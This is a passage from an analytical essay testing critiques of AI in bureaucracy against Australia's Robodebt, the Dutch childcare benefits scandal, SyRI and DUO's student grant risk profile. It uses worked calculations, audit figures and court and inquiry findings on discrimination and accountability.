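McQuillan's later essays say more about what happens inside an office that uses AI. *Predicted benefits, proven harms* (McQuillan, 2023) borrows the idea of thoughtlessness from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote about the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, and uses it to mean an inability to criticise instructions or reflect on consequences. McQuillan's *Public policymaking*, written for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British anti-poverty charity, adds a belief that "the correct ordering is being carried out". Software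 cannot reflect, so the charge matters only if the software makes the people around it reflect less. An official who would have questioned a colleague's hunch may accept a score because it looks like the product of a proper procedure.

He uses "epistemic injustice" to mean giving people's knowledge of their own situation less weight than an algorithm's abstractions. He connects it to a misuse of statistics, since a pattern that holds across a population may not hold for a particular person. For instance, a mother might know why her child missed school, while social services act on a prediction that the family is "troubled". As remedies, he proposes people's councils and "decomputing", which would give affected people more say and reduce reliance on large-scale computation.

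McQuillan names Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as disasters that officials could have prevented by listening to those affected. Robodebt fits both of his charges well, but it is harder to reconcile with his larger argument about AI, because officials used simple division rather than AI to override what people knew about their own lives.

### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

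Robodebt spread people's annual earnings evenly over 26 fortnights, which was unlawful because the benefit for each fortnight depended on what the person actually earned in it, as Community Legal Centres Australia explains in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. Claimants can earn A$100 without losing any of it, and then lose 50 cents for every further dollar they earn. If a claimant earns *e* dollars in a fortnight, where *e* is more than 100, the benefit is 500 − 0.5 × (*e* − 100), or zero if this is negative. The rates are illustrative, but they show how the false debts arose.

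| Claimant | Actual earnings | Correct benefit for the year | Benefit according to averaging | False debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady part-time worker, on benefit all year | A$300 every fortnight | A$10,400 | A$10,400 | None |
| Worker who loses her job and claims for 13 fortnights | A$2,000 for 13 fortnights, then nothing | A$6,500 | A$650 | A$5,850 |
| Student with a holiday job, on benefit all year | A$2,000 in 4 fortnights, otherwise nothing | A$11,000 | A$10,300 | A$700 |

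The woman who lost her job would have qualified for a benefit of only A$50 if she had earned the average of A$1,000 every fortnight, so the department asks her to return A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights when she had no wages. The student earned enough in the holidays to stop his benefit completely for four fortnights, and he rightly received the full amount for the other 22. Averaging spreads some of his holiday earnings into fortnights when he earned nothing.

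Averaging can also make mistakes in the claimant's favour. If the student had earned A$1,000 in each of the four fortnights, the same method would make him appear underpaid by A$1,100. But the scheme existed to recover overpayments, so these errors would not have offset the false debts.

Income averaging works only for people with steady earnings, and such people were rare. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* describes an analysis of government data that Professor Peter Whiteford prepared for the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme. The analysis showed that almost nobody who worked while on benefits had completely stable earnings, and that many people received benefits for only part of the year. Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use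 of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

A wrong calculation might have done limited damage if the department had used it only as a reason to check. But the department made recipients disprove debts from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so someone might need payslips from a café job that ended years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia observes that the department had the power to demand these records itself. It effectively shifted the burden of proof to individuals who often had neither the documents nor the money for advice.

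*The Automated Welfare State* reports that external tribunals corrected only 0.05 per cent of robodebts, and only for people with the resources or social connections to pursue a case. It says the tribunals failed as a safeguard because the government "gamed" the system.

### What the inquiry and the courts found

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. The Royal Commission heard from 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. Prime Minister Albanese's statement on the day of the report, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes its main finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, writes in her preface, published in Tasmanian Times'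 *Report* (2023), that she had expected to find out how "such a patently unreliable methodology" became part of government debt collection, but was startled by the many other ways the scheme failed the public.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, several of them about contact with claimants. It suggested a national telephone line for advocates and asked the agency to make adequate provision for vulnerable people who might struggle with a compliance programme. It also sent the government a sealed chapter that recommended referring several individuals for prosecution, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports on an investigation into six people whom the Royal Commission referred.

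The government reduced the debts to zero and settled a class action in 2020. In approving the settlement, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court called the scheme a "shameful chapter" and said its failure should have been obvious to the senior public servants in charge and, at different points, to the minister. A court approved a further settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the sum it had tried to collect.

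About 125,000 people were due compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In September 2026, Parliament passed a law so that the payments would not count as income in tax and benefit assessments. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported that the company that financed the case was appealing over its share.

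The harm fell on people who had claimed benefits and had uneven earnings. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* adds that many of them were among society's most vulnerable. This is strong evidence for the critique's claims about poverty and insecure work, but much weaker evidence about race. The averaging rule took no account of ethnicity, and to show indirect discrimination a researcher would need to know whether, say, Indigenous Australians received false debts more often than other claimants.

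### What Robodebt shows about the need for AI

Robodebt clearly shows that a government can do enormous harm to poor people without machine learning. The scheme used simple arithmetic that anyone who knew the rule could have checked with a calculator.

Several of McQuillan's premises still hold. The scheme reduced a year of irregular work to one number and acted on it from a distance. It also began as a budget measure, which fits what he says about austerity. But the case does not support his claim about core technical operations, because the scheme did not use them.

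*The Automated Welfare State* blames Robodebt on a "breakneck rush" to digital services and on failures of governance, design, ethics and law, rather than on automation itself. Computers had helped Australian benefits staff for decades, and they prevented some of the worst errors as the agency lost experienced people. The chapter contrasts Robodebt with a Swedish student support programme that compared records in a similar way but caused far less trouble. Swedish officials explained discrepancies in people's income and gave them an immediate chance to correct mistakes before sending a bill.

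Automation still contributed to the scale of the harm. If the office had needed to pay staff to examine each case, it could hardly have pursued more than 400,000 people on such flimsy evidence. When letters cost almost nothing to send, a department can make weak accusations in bulk and leave the accused to do the laborious work of checking them. Machine learning could make this worse by finding more people to accuse, or better by picking out the cases with real evidence of overpayment.

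### Categories that people cannot see

McQuillan writes that AI is "exactly like bureaucracy" in claiming neutrality through detached abstraction. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, agree that both are systems for classifying people, but they think the classifications differ in ways that matter politically. Bureaucratic categories, such as married or unmarried, are broad and easy to understand. Machine learning can produce narrow, unnamed categories that keep changing and that the people in them never see. It also discards less information than an official form, which is hard to reconcile with McQuillan's view that AI takes abstraction to an extreme.

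Farrell and Fourcade illustrate the difference with American credit. Lenders once openly refused loans in poor, mainly Black neighbourhoods, and anyone who looked at a map could see the pattern. After the law prohibited such discrimination, lenders turned to individual scores. Later, some used machine learning on weak signals such as the average battery level of a borrower's phone. Racial disparities persisted but were harder to see. People can campaign against a line on a map because everyone on the wrong side of it knows that they share a grievance, whereas borrowers with low scores may have little idea who else is in the same position, or why.

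On this account, Robodebt was an old-fashioned injustice because it applied one crude rule to everyone. People who received letters could discover that the same thing had happened to thousands of others, which must have helped them bring a class action, since class actions depend on a common wrong. If a model were used to accuse each claimant for a different combination of reasons, lawyers would find a common wrong much harder to show. AI might then not only intensify bureaucracy but also remove one way people have fought back against it.

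Most of Farrell and Fourcade's examples are commercial, including Netflix, YouTube and Amazon. A government tool may change far less often than a video feed, and an agency can publish the factors it uses. Their argument applies to public administration only where agencies also use methods that change often and are kept secret.

More broadly, Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and others treat large AI models as a social technology, comparable to markets and bureaucracies, rather than as minds in the making. All of these systems simplify a reality too complicated for anyone to grasp into a version people can use. Markets do this for production through prices, and bureaucracies do it for society through official categories. Such simplifications always lose something, but even severe critics of the state accept that large modern societies could not function without them.

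This weakens the idea that abstraction is wrong in itself. It is more useful to ask what a particular simplification leaves out and who suffers as a result. Robodebt left out the timing of earnings, so it harmed people with irregular earnings.

Farrell finds "remarkably little research" that systematically compares traditional bureaucratic decisions with AI decisions. Some of the work he cites favours officials because they can reconsider a category when they meet an unusual case, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with misplaced confidence. Optimists reply that an algorithm's goals are written down more precisely than the guidelines in an official manual. Without more direct comparisons, both McQuillan's claim that AI intensifies the harms of bureaucracy and the opposite claim remain hypotheses.

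### Responsibility and the case for impersonal rules

McQuillan argues in *Public policymaking* that nobody can be sure why a complex model produced a particular result, and that this removes "any route to due process". Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that AI need not have this effect. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat a machine as the decision-maker. In their view, ethics sinks result from design decisions about the technology and the institution, so leaders who allow them are negligent.

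One proposal sets three conditions for using AI in government. There must be clear and just lines of human accountability. Staff who use a system must be able to verify that it is working correctly. Agencies should introduce AI only where it does not weaken their ability to carry out the law legitimately or to keep the state stable over the long term.

An official can verify a system's output without understanding every calculation. Schmitz and Bryson give the example of a system that highlights disputed points in two documents. Even if its inner workings are obscure, an official can read the documents and see whether it found the right points. This is a good answer to McQuillan for tasks of that kind, but it works less well for predictions. An official who sees that a claimant has a 70 per cent risk of long-term unemployment cannot compare that figure with the outcome, which is still in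 the future. She can check how accurate the tool has been for past claimants, but not whether it is wrong about this one.

Robodebt supports Schmitz and Bryson's view that people choose to let responsibility disappear. Its central rule was easy to understand, and the inquiry could still trace decisions to individuals years later. The case also shows that understandable software is not enough on its own. Officials could have checked the method at any time, but those with the power to stop it did not do so for more than four years.

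Schmitz and Bryson are closer to McQuillan on thoughtlessness than their conclusion suggests. They warn that users tend to trust automated outputs too readily. They also warn that replacing many officials with similar software could remove the variety of moral outlooks that leads some people to question instructions or blow the whistle. With fewer such people, a government might carry out an extreme policy more easily.

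The most direct opposition to McQuillan's view of bureaucracy comes from the sociologist Paul du Gay. His *In Praise of Bureaucracy* (2000), which McQuillan cites in a footnote as his source for Bauman's remark about distance, defends bureaucracy against critics like Bauman. Du Gay sees impersonality as an ethical achievement. Good officials, he argues, set aside their private loyalties and enthusiasms and give citizens what the rules entitle them to, whoever they are. The case of the Dutch officials who gave a girl a smaller grant because she could sew shows the appeal of this view.

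From du Gay's point of view, Robodebt was not bureaucratic enough. A general rule protected claimants by requiring the department to use their actual fortnightly earnings, but the department ignored it. Holmes thought it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality". An official who strictly followed procedure would have helped claimants more than a sympathetic one who let the letters go out.

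This defence depends on the rules being good. McQuillan describes another Australian system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, which requires claimants to record their job-seeking activities on a digital dashboard and suspends their payments if they make a mistake, although many struggle with computers. Enforcing the requirement impartially does little to help someone who cannot use the dashboard. Du Gay's ideal official can warn a minister that a rule is cruel, but has to apply it once it is law. If Parliament had made averaging lawful in 2015, the woman who lost her job would still have received a bill for A$5,850.

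## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Unlike Robodebt, this scandal involved a model trained on past cases, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The scandal is therefore a better test of whether machine learning makes bureaucracy more harmful, although a harsh repayment rule, the conduct of officials and the courts also contributed to the harm.

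About 583,000 households receive the benefit, which pays part of the cost of registered childcare while parents work or study. The lowest earners get up to 96 per cent of their costs and the highest earners 33.3 per cent. The tax authority pays in advance, often before checking anything, and calculates the exact entitlement later. This helps parents but leaves the scheme open to fraud. One gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The authority had focused more on fraud since 2011, partly because of political choices, and this case strengthened that focus.

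### How the model chose applications

The tax authority began using its risk classification model in 2013. The director of benefits said it was meant to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments at the end of the year. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains that staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications and kept adding new ones. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its risk score.

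The training produced a scorecard that gave points for a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. Every month the model used it to score every application between 0 and 1. According to one employee, staff manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. The benefits department said that staff checked, in principle, every application above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring ones below that.

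One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The director said that lacking it raised the score but could not produce a high score on its own. On the scorecard for May 2018, the two possible answers differed by nine points, which is hard to interpret without the points for the other indicators. The regulator could document the indicator's use only from March 2016 to October 2018, but the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013.

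The model treated all foreign nationalities the same and counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, even if they also held another nationality. A news story in the AI Incident Database lists dual nationality as a big risk indicator, but the regulator found no such indicator on the scorecards.

Nationality has some bearing on entitlement, because a foreign parent must be living in the country lawfully. But the indicator counted against a Polish nurse registered with a Dutch municipality, even though she could qualify just as a Dutch nurse could. The model never used the more accurate test that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out, which was whether an applicant was Dutch, was an EU citizen registered with a municipality, or had a valid residence permit.

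### From a risk score to a debt

Suppose a mother on a low income has childcare costs of €12,500 a year. The state pays 96 per cent, or €12,000, and she owes the nursery the remaining €500. She is not Dutch, which contributes to a risk score of 0.85, so her application goes to a member of staff.

He can see that the system rated the application as risky, but not which indicators raised the score, so his review does not start from a neutral position. He holds back her payments and asks for evidence. If the evidence satisfies him, the department releases the money along with any arrears, and she has suffered a delay.

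Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the tax authority often refused to tell parents what was wrong or which document was missing. A missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own share, was enough for it to take back the whole benefit and stop future payments. A mother who received €12,000 in benefit and paid the nursery only €300 of her own €500 share could owe the state the full €12,000. If the authority had instead set the benefit at 96 per cent of the €12,300 the nursery received, she would have owed €192.

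The rule was hardest on poor families because they had received the most. A well-off family with the same childcare costs would have received about €4,160, so the same mistake would have cost it roughly a third as much.

Staff could also label the mother a fraudster, however minor the error. For parents with this label, a debt of more than €3,000, or benefits of more than €10,000 a year, automatically led to a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which nobody verified. The finding took away her right to repay in instalments, so she had to repay the €12,000 at once. According to Amnesty International, the authority used the €3,000 threshold solely to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. Debts could easily reach tens of thousands of euros, and some families lost their homes.

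### How unequal checks distort the data

The department kept adding examples to the training data, so the checks it made in one period could influence the scores in the next. Suppose two groups each submit 10,000 applications, and 10 per cent of each group's applications contain an error. Staff check a random sample from each group and find every error in it, but they check four times as many applications from group A as from group B.

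| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Applications with errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications checked | 2,000 | 500 |
| Errors found | 200 | 50 |
| Errors found, as a share of all applications | 2% | 0.5% |
| Errors found, as a share of checked applications | 10% | 10% |

The next model depends on how the agency treats unchecked applications. If it records them as correct, group A seems to make four times as many errors as group B. A model trained on these records could assign all 2,500 of the next checks to group A. Staff would find 250 errors, as many as before, but would record none in group B, even though that group still makes 1,000.

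If the agency trains the model only on checked applications, the error rate is 10 per cent in both groups and the loop does not start. This precaution fails if staff are stricter with group A, for instance by counting a missing signature as an error in group A but overlooking it in the other group.

There is some evidence that the Dutch model did not get stuck in such a loop over nationality. In the 2018 training, the nationality indicator no longer helped to predict errors, and it disappeared from the scorecard. The tax authority attributed this to better public information and a better application form, which had reduced the number of incorrect applications. A self-confirming loop should have kept the indicator in place. Other indicators may still have acted as proxies for nationality, though, even after the nationality indicator was gone.

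### Searches by nationality

The tax authority also used nationality outside the model. From 2013, a team called the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators looked for people who organised benefit fraud, and often investigated childcare providers. When the team received a tip, staff retrieved data on the parents involved, including their nationalities, and looked for signs that they formed a homogeneous group. Staff occasionally also looked up the parents' risk scores, but the tax authority said the team did not use the model to choose its cases.

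In January 2014, staff searched for everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for benefits, and found 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. The search followed a tip about 120 to 150 people whose income tax returns contained false deductions for donations. The tip was not about childcare, and the employee who passed it on suspected that somebody was exploiting Ghanaians. Staff found no clear link between nationality and misuse of the benefit. The next month they retrieved data on all 363 recent Bulgarian applicants, and a later evaluation classed 246 applicants in the Bulgarian case as risky.

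The search for Ghanaian nationals is a clear example of what Browne calls racializing surveillance, and it required only a database and someone willing to search it by nationality.

An investigation of a childcare provider could affect many families at once. Nextens, a Dutch tax news service, describes a nursery in Almere where the tax authority stopped benefits for half the parents, almost all of them of foreign origin. In 2016, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax authority was recording parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet.

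When the regulator asked about this in 2017, the tax authority said it had no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019, the director of benefits conceded that this reply was partly wrong and partly incomplete. The benefits system still held dual nationalities for 1.4 million people in May 2018. Outsiders trying to find out whether the authority was discriminating had therefore been working with false information for almost two years.

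### Nationality, race and income

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the indicator in the model and the searches by nationality were unlawful and discriminatory. But it did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. It could not establish that the tax authority intended to treat people differently by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that it would.

Amnesty International calls the same practices racial profiling. It argues that nationality is part of ethnicity, and that the authority assumed people of certain origins were more likely to commit fraud. It also cites officials who called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". Amnesty's account seems to fairly describe the attitude behind some of the searches. The model's indicator is weaker evidence of an attitude, since the authority may have kept it simply because it predicted errors. However, the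 regulator judged the indicator discriminatory without having to prove a hostile motive.

In June 2022, Statistics Netherlands (CBS) published figures on 10,265 families recognised as victims. About 70 per cent had a migration background, and Caribbean, Surinamese, Turkish and Moroccan Dutch families were the most over-represented.

These figures alone cannot separate the effect of origin from that of income. *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), a CBS study of child protection among the affected families, compares them with other families. The CBS analyses found that the victims' circumstances had already differed from those of most recipients before the tax authority pursued them, and that the applicant's country of origin raised the chance of becoming a victim more than any other characteristic. This is much stronger evidence about ethnic inequality than anything available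 for Robodebt.

However, the nationality indicator does not directly explain the pattern. People from the Caribbean parts of the Kingdom and most Surinamese Dutch people have Dutch nationality, so the model would have counted them as Dutch. Their over-representation must have had other causes, such as the model's other indicators, the investigations of childcare providers, or full repayment, which tended to hit low-income families hardest. Deleting the nationality field would not have removed these causes.

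The scandal also raised fears about children taken into care. GGZ Totaal, a mental health magazine, reported that the authorities had removed 1,675 children of affected families from their homes, and that 555 had not returned. Prime Minister Mark Rutte denied that the scandal was the only cause, but agreed with the children's ombudsman that it had led to poverty and stress, which increased the risk of removal. According to the CBS analyses, affected families were subject to child protection measures much more often than most families, but no more often than families with similar characteristics. This makes it doubtful that the scandal greatly increased the overall number of such measures, though it may well have been the deciding factor for some families.

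### Inquiries, compensation and accountability

Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble, and in August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. Parliament did not appoint a committee of inquiry until July 2020. Its report that December, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), found that parents had gone for years without any real chance of proving their innocence. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 and admitted that parents with foreign or dual nationality had been more likely to face investigation.

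A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more broadly, published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") in February 2024. It blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the government.

Individuals faced fewer consequences. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, and Rutte returned as prime minister a year after resigning. The data protection regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million as the person responsible for the tax authority, according to Computable, a technology news site. The junior finance minister had already accepted the regulator's conclusions (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). A fine on a ministry comes out of public funds, so it mainly serves as an official statement that the state broke the law.

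The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward, and 19,000 had received this sum or more. For the mother with a debt of €12,000, €30,000 would be generous if the debt were all she had suffered, but much less so if she had also lost her home. Reviews that summer found the procedure so complicated that it was nearly unworkable, and some parents could expect to wait years.

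Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered nothing for the discrimination itself. Several dozen people complained of discrimination to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the national human rights institute, which decided to demand access to the tax authority's data. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

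### How much harm would have remained without the model

The model helped decide whose applications staff examined. The all-or-nothing repayment rule turned a €192 problem into a €12,000 debt. Officials withheld explanations, applied fraud labels and searched by nationality. They also had a bad incentive, because the tax authority had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to pay for itself.

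The courts could have stopped the full repayments sooner. Amnesty International cites a March 2017 judgment by the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, to show how much parents had to repay. The Council accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the tax authority could reduce the benefit in proportion to what a parent had paid. Parliament had not changed the law in the meantime, so a milder reading had been possible all along. This is a problem for du Gay's defence of officials who faithfully apply the rules, because both the officials and the judges had settled on an unnecessarily cruel reading of the law.

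Most of the financial harm would probably have happened without the model. The harsh approach began in 2011, two years before the model, and the team that pursued childcare providers chose its cases in other ways. Staff would still have needed a way to decide whom to check, and Dutch authorities had tried several. Zajko mentions a system from the mid-2000s that compared a home's water use with the number of people who claimed to live there.

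A rough calculation supports this. At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected 7,200 applications for staff to check in six years, far fewer than the 42,000 parents who had come forward by 2021. The true figure could be higher, since the department also said it checked every application scoring above 0.8. But many of the parents the model selected must have passed the check.

Without the all-or-nothing rule, foreign parents would still have faced discrimination because of the model, through more delays and demands for paperwork, but a small mistake would have led to a small debt. The rule therefore explains more of the financial ruin than the model does, though the model helps explain why some people were more exposed to the rule than others. Amnesty International similarly calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal.

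The scandal partly supports the critique of AI as super-charged bureaucracy. The model made an existing suspicion of foreigners part of a routine calculation, and even the staff who acted on its output could not see the reasons for it. But most of the harm came from older powers to reclaim money and refuse explanations.

### SyRI and the right to privacy

Another Dutch fraud detection system, *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI), reached court before most of these findings came out. It was separate from the childcare benefits model and combined records from different parts of the state to look for several kinds of fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the tax authority, municipalities, welfare agencies, the police and the public prosecutor were among the bodies that could take part. The law allowed them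 to use 17 categories of data, each of which could cover a lot of information.

For each project, the participants first chose a risk model and sent their data to the Information Bureau. The bureau replaced identifying details with codes, linked the records and compared them with the risk model. It then restored the identities in the suspicious cases and sent these to the Ministry of Social Affairs, which analysed them further before passing on the names of people worth investigating.

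The government gave a few examples of what might be suspicious. Two people who live together but report different addresses may be claiming too much, because couples who live apart can get higher benefits. A sharp rise in someone's bank balance, or ownership of several garages and vehicles, may point to hidden assets. But the government kept the risk models, the algorithm and the ministry's method of analysis secret, even from parliament and the court, arguing that fraudsters could use them to avoid detection.

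The data protection regulator and the Council of State, as legal adviser, had criticised the plans for putting hardly any limit on the data. Parliament passed the legislation without debate. Civil rights groups, a national council for benefit claimants and the country's largest trade union confederation later sued the state.

In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology to do it. But it could not conclude that SyRI's interference with private life was necessary and proportionate, as Article 8 requires, because the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The state had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or submitted a risk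 report about them. The legislation also did too little to limit the data to what each investigation needed.

The judges were also concerned about discrimination. SyRI had been used only in poor neighbourhoods that the government called "problem districts", and the court saw a risk that it would inadvertently make connections based on low income or an immigrant background. Investigating only these districts would also produce one-sided records that can start a feedback loop. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, but claimants could hardly have proved that it had, because the risk models were secret.

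The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. It probably lost little by doing so, since the system seems never to have been very successful at finding fraud. The court did not decide whether SyRI fell under the European ban on certain fully automated decisions, and it gave no general verdict on fraud detection software. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think that a similar system might survive a legal challenge if the government were more open about it. The ruling leaves open whether an agency could lawfully publish its risk indicators, inform the people it investigates and still look for fraud mainly in poor neighbourhoods.

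## Testing for bias in Dutch student grants and Amsterdam welfare applications

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch agency Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO) gave more than 350,000 students a risk score to look for misuse of student grants. The government kept SyRI's risk models secret, but DUO's criteria were public from 2012, in letters to parliament and court judgments. Even so, Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), an external review of DUO's system, found no sign that politicians, journalists, lawyers or campaigners had warned the agency about possible bias. Nobody measured how the scores affected students from migrant families until 2024. Amsterdam, by contrast, checked its welfare application model for bias before using it on real cases.

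### How DUO scored students

DUO paid a grant to students who lived away from their parents, and some students claimed it by registering at an address where they did not live. Officials designed a risk profile in workshops in 2010, relying largely on experience and common sense. They set its weights with data on 934 students but left no record of how they had chosen those students, so unequal checks in the past may have skewed the weights. Unlike the childcare benefits model, the profile did not learn from new cases.

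It worked by simple arithmetic:

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Younger students and those living closer to their parents got more points, from 5 for a student over 25 who lived more than 50 kilometres away to 120 for an 18-year-old in the same postcode as their parents. The adjustment added as many as 30 points for some older students who had lived at the same address since their teens. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. If DUO did not know how far away the parents lived, the student scored zero and was classed as "unknown".

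Two 21-year-olds who both live three kilometres from their parents would each get 65 points. If one is on a basic vocational course and the other is at university, the vocational student scores 1.2 × 65 = 78, which counts as high risk, while the university student scores 0.8 × 65 = 52, which counts as medium risk. If the vocational student moved 30 kilometres away, her score would drop to 24.

### Why the rules needed no data on ethnicity

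DUO held no data on students' migration background, and the formula did not refer to it. But education and distance from the parents' home were both proxies for it, as Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) showed with figures from Statistics Netherlands. In 2014, 22 per cent of grant recipients had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or at least one parent had been born outside Europe. They made up 63 per cent of recipients on the lowest vocational courses and 13 per cent at university. Their share was also about four times as high among students living within a kilometre of their parents as among those living more than 50 kilometres away.

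Students with a non-European background were older on average, and older students got fewer points, but this did not cancel out the effects of education and distance.

Algorithm Audit found no evidence that DUO intended to discriminate. After the childcare benefits scandal, DUO checked its profile for direct discrimination and concluded there was none, but it does not seem to have checked for indirect discrimination.

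### From the score to a home visit

For each region, a DUO employee worked through a list of students and their scores, in principle from the highest score down. The employee could see names, birth dates and addresses, and chose which students an outside firm should visit at home. The number of visits depended on the firm's capacity.

Staff had written instructions to look for students who lived near their parents, or who lived with a family with young children or with unrelated elderly people. Couples, single parents and residents of student houses were exempt. DUO had exempted student houses after checking 366 residents in Groningen in 2013, when it found little misuse and ran into practical and legal difficulties.

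The instructions made staff count distance twice. In 2014, students living in the same postcode as their parents had scores 3.7 times the average, but were 8.3 times as likely as average to get a visit. Algorithm Audit thinks the instructions are the likely reason for the difference.

The process found misuse far more often than random checks did. In random samples, DUO found misuse by 3.6 per cent of students in 2014 and 3.8 per cent in 2017. Among students selected with the help of the profile, the rate was 38.9 per cent in 2014 and 35.3 per cent in 2019. These rates reflect both the profile and the employees' choices, so they do not show that every part of the formula was useful. The random samples covered only 387 and 293 students, about 25 of whom in total had misused the grant, and they gave no consistent support for using education or age. There was better support for some of the distance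 categories.

### Measuring bias with data on origin

For its second audit, Algorithm Audit obtained figures on the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients. Statistics Netherlands supplied group totals rounded to the nearest ten, so the auditors never saw an individual's background. They compared the make-up of the student population with that of the groups remaining after each step, and counted large differences as bias.

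The published totals and percentages for 2014 are enough to reconstruct the main result. The counts below are approximate.

| | Non-European migration background | All other students |
|---|---|---|
| Grant recipients | 54,700 | 193,950 |
| Rated high risk | 15,410 (28%) | 27,390 (14%) |
| Visited at home | 1,780 | 1,030 |
| Visited, and misuse found | 1,070 | 170 |
| Visited, but no misuse found | 710 | 860 |
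| Visits that found no misuse, per 1,000 recipients | 13 | 4.4 |

Students with a non-European background were therefore twice as likely to get a high rating, about six times as likely to get a visit and three times as likely to get a visit that found nothing. Algorithm Audit compares them only with students of Dutch origin and reports almost the same ratios (2.0, 6.2 and 3.0).

Most of the disparity in visits arose after the software had rated the students, when staff made their selection. Among students with a high rating, staff were 5.5 times as likely to pick those with a non-European background as those of Dutch origin. By 2019 the grant was mainly for vocational students, and the profile gave students with a non-European background a high rating slightly less often than students of Dutch origin, partly because many of the former had parents whose address DUO did not know. Staff still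 selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often.

The auditors found no evidence that individual employees were prejudiced, but they did not investigate why the manual selection was so uneven. The exemption for student houses and the instructions to pick students who lived near their parents may have contributed. The auditors also could not examine the visits themselves.

This last gap matters because visits found misuse 60 per cent of the time among students with a non-European background and 17 per cent among everyone else. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of cases in the first group mostly to excessive checking. But extra checks alone would raise the number of cases, not the share of visits that found misuse. Misuse may have been more common among the students selected from that group, or investigators may have judged them more harshly. Objections to DUO's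 decisions succeeded equally often whatever the student's origin, which is weak evidence against harsher judgement. The random samples were too small to settle the question.

If DUO had visited 2,810 students at random in 2014, about 620 would have had a non-European background, and nearly all of those visits would have found no misuse. That is only slightly fewer than the 710 fruitless visits this group actually received. Fruitless visits to everyone else would have risen much more, from 860 to over 2,000, and DUO would have caught about 100 students misusing the grant instead of 1,240. Compared with random selection, DUO's process therefore spared many honest students a visit, but hardly any of them were from non-European families.

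### Searching for bias without data on origin

Few agencies can get figures like these, since European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tried to find the bias without them. Their tool puts all students in one cluster, then repeatedly splits the cluster in which the chosen measure of bias varies most. The researchers chose the share of students with a high rating as their measure. They applied the standard of demographic parity, which requires that share to be equal across groups.

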